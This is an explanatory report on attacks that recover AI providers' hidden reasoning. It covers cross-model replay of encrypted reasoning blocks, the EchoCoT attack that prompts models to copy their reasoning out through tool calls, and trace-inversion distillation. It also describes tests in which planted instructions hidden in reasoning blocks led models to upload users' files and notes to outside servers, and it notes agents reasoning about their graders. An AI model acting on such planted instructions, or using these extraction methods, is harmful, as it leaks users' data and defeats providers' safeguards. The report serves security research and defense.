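Panfilov and colleagues wrote that after the providers acknowledged their report, "we were unable to launch the same attacks." According to a statement at the end of the study, its methods could no longer reproduce the results of the main accuracy test as of August 2026, because of changes the providers had made. In the account published by Snyk, the team wrote that the attacks "no longer reproduce against their APIs".

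These statements apply to smaller models because each attack relied on one to write out the reasoning. The results would have reproduced if Haiku 4.5, Luna and Robotics 1.6 had still been copying out stronger models' blocks in response to the same requests. The best available evidence is therefore that the known attack stopped working on those three models.

The retest provides much less evidence about other models. The main accuracy test took blocks from 17 models but used only three models to read them. In three of the 17 pairings, a model read its own block, and a fourth involved Claude Opus 4.6, which was not in the July compatibility table. That leaves 13 of the 70 combinations of different models that worked in July. The researchers may have retried some of the other 57, but they don't report doing so. For example, their statements don't cover Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reading a block from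 Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The phrase "the same attacks" also excludes new ones. In July, an attack worked on Luna only after the researchers varied their approach, and a new approach might work again. According to the study, providers can change their systems without notice, so an attack that stopped working in August could have started working again since.

Later reports that the flaw was fixed add no new tests. They all rely on a single team, which did not say how many times it had tried. Willison wrote, "Sadly it looks like this has now been fixed", and then quoted the team's sentence. Qu and colleagues cite the team's study in a footnote, and one of the study's co-authors wrote the Snyk account.

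The tighter checks that Panfilov and colleagues credit in the Snyk account included making each block valid only for the model that produced it. If every provider had done this for every model, no smaller model could have read a block from a stronger one.

But according to Anthropic's documentation, Haiku 4.5 can still read Opus 4.8's reasoning. If the documentation is right, only Haiku's refusals or a filter would prevent it from revealing that reasoning, and those are harder to verify than a rule that stops Haiku from receiving the reasoning at all. This is the best reason to think a smaller Claude model could still be exposed, although it isn't evidence that one is.

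### Did anyone report in August that smaller models were still exposed?

Security Arsenal's *Encrypted LLM Reasoning Traces Can Be Recovered* (2026) comes closest to such a report. The security company posted it on 17 August, a week after the study. The post calls the technique "published and reproducible today" and says there is no patch. It bases this on a write-up by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, but it doesn't say which models Rehberger tested or when, and it doesn't mention using a smaller model to read a stronger model's blocks.

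Its technical explanation also conflicts with the study. According to Security Arsenal, an attacker can recover the reasoning offline by analysing patterns in the encrypted text. Panfilov and colleagues instead relied on the provider's server to decrypt every block. An offline method would be far more serious, because a provider could not protect blocks that an attacker already had. The post contains no evidence that anyone has found one.

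The study's conclusion includes advice that providers "pay close attention to their least capable or legacy models", because attackers can use these to get around the safeguards on stronger ones. This advice is based on the July tests and is not a finding that such models remained exposed after the patches. According to the Snyk account, many people responded to the study by sharing reports of similar techniques, but the account gives no models, dates or results.

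### Can models be made to disclose their own reasoning?

Qu and colleagues at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany attacked the model that did the reasoning rather than a cheaper related model. Their EchoCoT attack targets a model during a series of tool calls, while its reasoning is still in context, and prompts it several times to copy that reasoning out through a tool. A second AI model refines the wording of these prompts in advance. It judges each copy against the provider's reported count of reasoning tokens and, if available, the reasoning summary.

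Binding does not prevent this, because the reasoning stays with the model, account and conversation that produced it.

The team first tested three models whose reasoning it could read, so it could compare each copy with the original. It counted a copy as a success if its length was within 10% of the original's and at least 90% of the original's tokens appeared in matching passages. On 360 questions, the attack succeeded 66.4% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 41.9% with GLM-5.2 and 30.8% with Qwen3.5-Plus. Simply asking for the reasoning in the next turn never worked. In one case, DeepSeek reproduced about 21,000 tokens of reasoning, and only three of the 1,132 lines differed from the original, all in how it wrote mathematical symbols.

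These tests also help show how reliably a matching length indicates a nearly word-for-word copy, which matters for the August study too. The team's counts of successes and failures on 660 questions per model imply that copies within 10% of the right length were also nearly word for word about 97% of the time for DeepSeek, 92% for GLM and 78% for Qwen. Length is therefore a fairly good guide, but for some models a noticeable share of the copies that pass the length check are reworded.

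With Claude and Gemini, the team had only lengths and summaries to go on. It put 400 questions to each of five models.

| Model | Recovered text within 10% of reported length | Within 30% | Claims in the summary that the recovered text supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 58.5% | 95.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 32.0% | 61.8% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.3% | 30.1% | 85.0% |
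| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 78.0% | 98.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.0% | 82.8% | 99.4% |

The final column covers only recovered texts that were within 30% of the reported length and had a summary from the provider. It shows that these texts cover the right topics, but a fresh explanation from a model that solved the problem again would also support most of the summary.

The figures for Claude in the first column are probably too low. The team could not count tokens the way Anthropic does, so it used a public substitute, which can give a different total for the same text. A consistent difference would push accurate copies outside the 10% band, which may be why about two-thirds of the Claude results were off by 10% to 30%.

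These results don't show that smaller models are easier to attack. Opus 4.6 is larger than Sonnet 4.6 but was no more resistant. That comparison isn't quite fair, because Opus seldom gave a summary and the team therefore tuned its attack on Opus by length alone. All three Gemini models come from Google's cheaper, faster lines, so there is no large Gemini model to compare them with. The oldest had the most matches within 10% and the newest had the fewest, but three models are too few to separate the effect of age from that of size. The team did not report results for Haiku 4.5, Luna or Robotics 1.6, the smaller models that the August study relied on.

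The paper gives no success rate for OpenAI's models. It reports that the attack failed to recover the reasoning of GPT models, and its examples come from o4-mini, an older small model. In one example, o4-mini identified the request as an attack and refused. In another, it wavered and revealed a fragment of what looks like its reasoning. It also disclosed hidden instructions that matched a version already made public. Without a success rate, it is hard to judge how well o4-mini resisted the attack, but it seems to have done so better than Opus 4.6. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from GPT-6 Astra, a larger model, succeeded more than half the time.

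Qu and colleagues don't say when they tested the commercial models. They cite the August study, so they finished their paper after it appeared, but they may have run the tests earlier. They say they reported the attack to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, but don't mention any reply. OpenAI has since described classifiers that check what a model writes into its tool calls, a defence suited to this attack.

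The team also tested defences on the three models whose reasoning it could read, using 100 questions. With no defence, the attack succeeded 46.0% of the time on average. Deleting the reasoning after the first tool call reduced this to zero, but would leave a model unable to continue its work properly. A standing instruction not to reveal reasoning reduced it to 5.0%, or 9.7% after the attackers adapted. Hiding the number of reasoning tokens reduced it to 14.7%, but it rose to 30.3% because the attackers could estimate the number from the total. A standing instruction might suit an older model that a provider doesn't want to retrain, although the attack still succeeded against DeepSeek 29% of the time.

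EchoCoT is less dangerous to customers than replay was, because the attacker must be running the conversation in which the model reasons. The attack therefore cannot decode a block from a stranger's published log. An attack on a smaller model reveals only that model's own reasoning, which is less useful to a distiller than a stronger model's.

### Why might a cheaper or older model get protection later?

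One reason is that a provider has to train and test each model separately to refuse requests for hidden reasoning, and leaks from its strongest model would harm it most. An older model may also be close to retirement, which makes retraining it harder to justify.

Old features can also leave smaller models exposed. Willison points out that the attack on Haiku 4.5 used an API feature that Anthropic had removed from its 4.6 models but that still worked in Haiku. Providers often keep such features on older models because customers' programs depend on them. A smaller model that is replaced less often can therefore keep a weakness for longer, even if nobody has decided to protect it less.

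Providers also introduce changes in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on its August update, says that ChatGPT received new versions of Sol and Luna on 6 August, while the coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions. Although the update was unrelated to reasoning blocks, it shows that one model name can cover two versions at once, so a test of Luna in one product may not apply to another.

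Cheaper models are sometimes protected first, however. Anthropic's account check covers Haiku 5.5 but not the more expensive Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which came out earlier.

A model's absence from a list of protections does not prove that it is vulnerable. Anthropic's check on the preceding conversation doesn't cover Haiku 4.5, yet the known attack through that model stopped working. Providers have good reason not to publish details of their filters, since attackers would read them. A coverage list can show which blocks the server will pass to a model, but not whether the model will copy them out or whether a filter will catch the copy.

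### What test would settle the matter?

A useful test would send new, unaltered blocks from a strong model to a smaller one and measure separately whether the smaller model could read them and whether it would write them out. To check whether the smaller model can read a block, the tester could give the strong model a random eight-digit number to use in its reasoning. A smaller model that received only the block would have a one in 100 million chance of guessing the number. Repeating the requests without the block would show how often the smaller model made up plausible reasoning.

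The number of attempts would matter, especially if none succeeded. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A run of 300 failures would suggest that the method works less than 1% of the time. It would take about 1,500 to suggest a rate below 0.2%, which is what OpenAI reported for GPT-6.2 Astra. Even then, the result would apply only to the methods tried, so the test should include new ones. Providers are in the best position to run it because they can compare any recovered text with the original. Outsiders would need the providers' permission.

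A test of Anthropic's models would send blocks from Opus 4.8 to Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5, since the documentation allows both to read them. It would need one account opened before 31 August and one opened later, because the check on the preceding conversation covers Haiku 5.5 only for newer accounts. If both models read the blocks but never disclose them, Anthropic's refusals and filters are working. Blocks from Opus 5.5 would make a useful comparison, because the server should drop them before they reach either Haiku model.

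OpenAI's case should be easier to settle. Its guide is inconsistent about whether Luna can read Sol's reasoning, but the API reports when it removes a reasoning block and why, so a tester could find out whether Luna receives the reasoning without trying to extract it. If the API removes the block, Luna can't disclose it. Otherwise, the tester could check whether Luna will write it out. OpenAI could also repeat its November test on its cheaper models and publish the results beside those for Astra.

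Google's models would need the widest test, because the company has not explained its fix. The tester should send blocks from Gemini 3.1 Pro to each of the cheaper Gemini models that could read them in July, including Robotics 1.6. If Robotics 1.6 refused but Flash Lite wrote out the reasoning, Google would have fixed the model the researchers used without fixing the flaw itself. If none of the models could repeat the eight-digit number, Google would probably have stopped passing them the blocks.

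## What do the patches leave exposed?

### Logs published before the fixes

Before August 2026, developers published thousands of session logs that still contained the reasoning blocks. Sources disagree about whether anyone can still read those blocks. In a comment on Schneier on Security's *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (2026), a reader quoted the security company NSFOCUS's warning that logs shared before the fix "still face the risk of being decoded". Panfilov and colleagues, who had decoded such logs, wrote that their attacks stopped working after they told the providers.

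Both statements can be true. The researchers described what happened when they retried their own methods, while NSFOCUS warned of a risk to files that may stay online for years. But the NSFOCUS passage gives no example of an old block that someone decoded after the fixes.

What the patches leave exposed depends partly on whether the providers' servers still accept old blocks, and Anthropic's apparently do. Most of the Claude blocks published before August probably came from older models. Anthropic's developer documentation still lists those models' blocks as readable by every Claude model, and it mentions no account restriction on them and no retired keys. If the documentation is complete, a stranger can still get Anthropic's server to decrypt a block from an old log, and only a model's refusal or an output filter would stop them from seeing the text.

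It is unclear whether OpenAI's fix covers blocks made before it. OpenAI's API now drops any block that arrives from another organisation, and its guide does not limit this rule to new models. But according to Panfilov and colleagues, blocks made before the fixes carry no record of the user or session. OpenAI could apply the rule to them only if it recorded their owners elsewhere or if it drops every block without an owner's label. Google has not explained its fix.

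Each company could largely settle the matter by confirming that it has retired the keys it used before August, but it would also have to destroy them. If a company only stopped accepting old blocks, a thief who later found the key in a backup could decrypt every public log without going through the company's server.

No fix can recover text that someone has already copied. Green described the replays between accounts on 29 May, and the researchers' attack still worked in early July, so anyone who found the method in those weeks could have decoded public logs in bulk, as the researchers did. The operators of the July campaign against OpenAI were also trying to extract reasoning, although there is no evidence that they used public logs. A developer whose log was online that summer cannot tell whether someone decoded it, because the decoding would have happened in the other person's account.

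### What should people who share logs do?

A developer who cleans a log usually searches for a password and replaces it with a placeholder. Neither this search nor an automatic scanner for leaked keys can find a copy inside a reasoning block, because encryption has turned it into random-looking characters. The server also rejects any block that has been changed, so the developer can't cut out just the password and must either keep the whole block or remove it.

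In the account published by Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues advise people to treat any log they shared with its blocks as a possible disclosure of everything the model reasoned about. For someone who has already published one, the order of the repairs matters:

1. Replace every password, key or token that the agent handled, including any it found in files or remembered from earlier work. Deleting the log does nothing about a key that somebody has already copied, but cancelling the key makes the copy useless.
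2. Remove the blocks from the published log. In a code repository this includes the stored history, because an ordinary deletion leaves the old version available. Copies that other people made may survive anyway, which is why the credentials come first.
3. Strip the blocks from future logs before sharing them, along with OpenAI's encrypted compaction items, which also carry reasoning.

Readers of a log lose almost nothing when the blocks are stripped, since they are not supposed to be able to read them. But if someone wants to resume the session, the model has to continue without its earlier reasoning. The newest Claude models already drop blocks that come from another account, so leaving the blocks in would not help someone else resume the session on those models.

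Nobody can cancel a name or a home address, so the only real protection for personal information is to remove the blocks before sharing. The study also advises against keeping raw transcripts in shared repositories and workspaces, even after someone has cleaned the visible text. A session needs its blocks while it is running, but a company can delete them afterward.

People who download logs face a different risk, because a block may contain a planted instruction. In one test, o4-mini reasoned about an instruction to back up presentations to an outside server. The researchers moved the resulting block into a new conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol and asked for a script to add a slide to a presentation. The script added the slide and uploaded the presentation. In a longer test, Opus 4.7 resumed a research session from a log containing a planted block from Haiku 4.5. Opus kept notes on its methods,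 as the block instructed, and uploaded them after every change. Nothing in the visible conversation revealed either instruction.

Training a model not to write out its reasoning doesn't stop instructions planted in encrypted reasoning blocks, because the model only has to act on the reasoning. An account check does stop them, but Anthropic's check doesn't cover blocks from Haiku 4.5. The researchers say they could no longer launch their attacks after reporting them, but they give no separate result for planted instructions. Anyone resuming a stranger's session should remove the blocks first.

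### The model still has to read its reasoning

Binding restricts where a block works, but it can't rule out disclosure. The model that continues a conversation has to read its earlier reasoning, and it may repeat anything it can read. Panfilov and colleagues therefore describe encrypted reasoning as only "semi-hidden", however good the encryption is.

Even with every check in place, the owner of a block can continue the original conversation and ask the model for the reasoning. The EchoCoT attack by Qu and colleagues works this way.

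The patches protect privacy better than they prevent distillation. An account check stops a stranger with a copied log, but a distiller who pays for the conversation passes every check and only has to get past the model's training and the provider's filters. Those defenses can be very effective, as OpenAI's 0.2% extraction rate for GPT-6.2 Astra suggests, but they give no guarantee. Storing the reasoning on the provider's server would not remove the problem, since the server would still have to pass it to the model.

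Developers should also be careful about assuming that a secret is safe in a model's reasoning, whether it is a discount code from a public chatbot's instructions or a hidden word the model chose for a game. Panfilov and colleagues warn users never to treat encrypted reasoning as confidential storage.

The side channel described in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* can reveal such a secret even if the model never writes it down. Green's best remedy was for models to check whether a request is allowed before reasoning about it, but he noted that the check often requires reasoning too.

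### Can a distiller manage without the blocks?

A distiller can also make up useful reasoning from what a provider shows every customer. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, call their method trace inversion. They first published it in March, before Green's post, and it doesn't use encrypted blocks at all. It works in four steps:

1. They collected 10,000 questions with the answers and full reasoning of R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and condensed each piece of reasoning into a summary in OpenAI's style.
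2. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to reverse the process. Given a question, an answer and a summary, it wrote out long reasoning that could have led there.
3. They put 10,000 different questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, at a cost of about $173, and had the trained model expand each answer and summary into full-length reasoning.
4. They trained a "student", another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, on the expanded reasoning and tested it.

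The student model scored 76.0% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 68.4% when trained on answers alone, but that gain looks less impressive beside the paper's other results.

| What the student was trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench (science and mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% | 0.8% |
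| Its answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Reasoning reconstructed from its answers and summaries | 76.0% | 43.7% | 28.9% |
| Reasoning reconstructed from its answers alone | 71.8% | 41.6% | 27.7% |
| R1's own reasoning | 72.2% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

Training on the answers alone made the student worse than it was at the start. Compared with the original student, the gain in mathematics was 4.8 percentage points instead of 7.6, and programming did not improve. Training on R1's reasoning, which anyone can obtain without sending OpenAI any questions, worked as well on JEEBench and better on programming. Small differences may also be noise, because the paper elsewhere reports a different score, 77.6%, for what appears to be the same mathematics test with the same number of questions.

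But this was a hard test for the method because R1 is about as good at mathematics as GPT-5.4 mini, so there was little to gain from copying GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning. Zhang and colleagues expect trace inversion to help most when the target is much stronger than any model whose reasoning the distiller can already read. One of their experiments supports this. They replaced R1 with a much weaker open model and trained a student on that model's reasoning. The student scored 63.2% on MATH500. When they instead used the weak model only to learn how to expand GPT-5.4 mini's summaries, the student scored 73.2%. Using more questions also raised the score, to 80.8% with R1 and 15,000 questions.

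The reconstructions differ from the hidden reasoning, though the team could check this only with R1 as the target, since its reasoning is public. Reconstructions made with the weaker model's help were about 81% as long as R1's reasoning and overlapped with it only moderately in wording. Training on them gave almost the same mathematics score as training on the originals (71.8% against 72.2%), but a lower JEEBench score (36.3% against 43.7%). When the team trained the reconstructing model on R1's own reasoning, its reconstructions led to a higher mathematics score (74.4%) than the originals did. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the reconstructions leaving out the dead ends found in real reasoning.

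Trace inversion therefore limits what the patches can achieve against distillation. A distiller who can no longer decode blocks can use reconstructed reasoning instead, which is sometimes nearly as useful. The patches still protect whatever extra value the real reasoning has. In OpenAI's November test, student models learned more from exact reasoning than from summaries, but the test did not include reconstructed reasoning, so how much extra value the real reasoning has for the strongest models is still unknown.

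For privacy, the patches lose nothing. A reconstruction cannot reveal a password that appeared only in the hidden reasoning, except by a lucky guess.

### Should providers hide the reasoning at all?

Zhang and colleagues argue that hiding reasoning deprives users of transparency without preventing theft. A provider could fairly reply that it only needs to make copying slower, more expensive or less accurate. The mathematics results suggest that withholding summaries would hinder distillers further, since reconstructions made without them barely improved the student model. But it would also take away the only account of the reasoning that customers get.

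Customers pay for hidden reasoning, as Anthropic's documentation notes, but they can't verify how much they are billed for. The August extraction gave outsiders a rare way to check, and the recovered texts were about as long as the providers had reported. Outsiders lost that check when the providers fixed the flaw.

The August study gives some support to the argument from harmful content. The researchers asked Opus 4.8 to think about which cars are easy to steal, and why, but to answer only with advice for manufacturers. The model answered with ordinary security advice, but its recovered reasoning named vulnerable makes and described their weaknesses. Panfilov and colleagues accept that it seems beneficial for a model to be able to consider such material without passing it on.

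But harmful content is a reason to hide only some reasoning. The main reason to encrypt all of it is to guard against distillation. If providers were concerned only about harmful content, they could encrypt just the flagged passages, as Anthropic did in 2025, though this would be safe only if their systems flagged every dangerous passage.

Panfilov and colleagues object that customers can't see what a block contains about them or how it influenced the model. Anthropic acknowledges in its help article that blocks can hold private information that isn't visible in a transcript. Customers supplied most of this information themselves and can delete a block whenever they like, but that doesn't help those who don't know which blocks to delete. The researchers ask providers at least to tell customers when personal information enters the hidden reasoning, and to publish exactly how the encryption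 protects it. Providers could do both without giving distillers any reasoning to copy.

Summaries are a poor substitute for raw reasoning if they misrepresent it. In the recovered reasoning for the geometry problem, Opus 4.8 recalled the answer, attributed the problem to the wrong year's competition, and considered a different answer before deciding to calculate. The summary described a steady derivation instead. Some of the recovered GPT reasoning was so clipped that it was hard to follow, and a fluent summary hides that too. Raw reasoning also leaves out things that influenced the model, as Anthropic reported in 2025, but a summary can add further errors that only someone with the original can find.

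Panfilov and colleagues also want more people to be able to watch for misbehaviour, arguing that a broad group of users could oversee models better than a few specialists inside the companies. The text they recovered included agents reasoning about the grader that would score their work, and models assessing their own alignment, or how well their aims match what their developers intended. Outside researchers rarely see such material from commercial models.

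OpenAI gave the providers' strongest answer in 2024, when it argued that showing customers the raw reasoning would give a company a motive to tidy it up in training, making it unreliable as evidence. Panfilov and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest that providers might eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models. By then, the models' training would be over and competitors would gain less from copying them. A company that expected to publish the reasoning later might still tidy it up during training, but it would have less reason to than if customers could read it from the first day.
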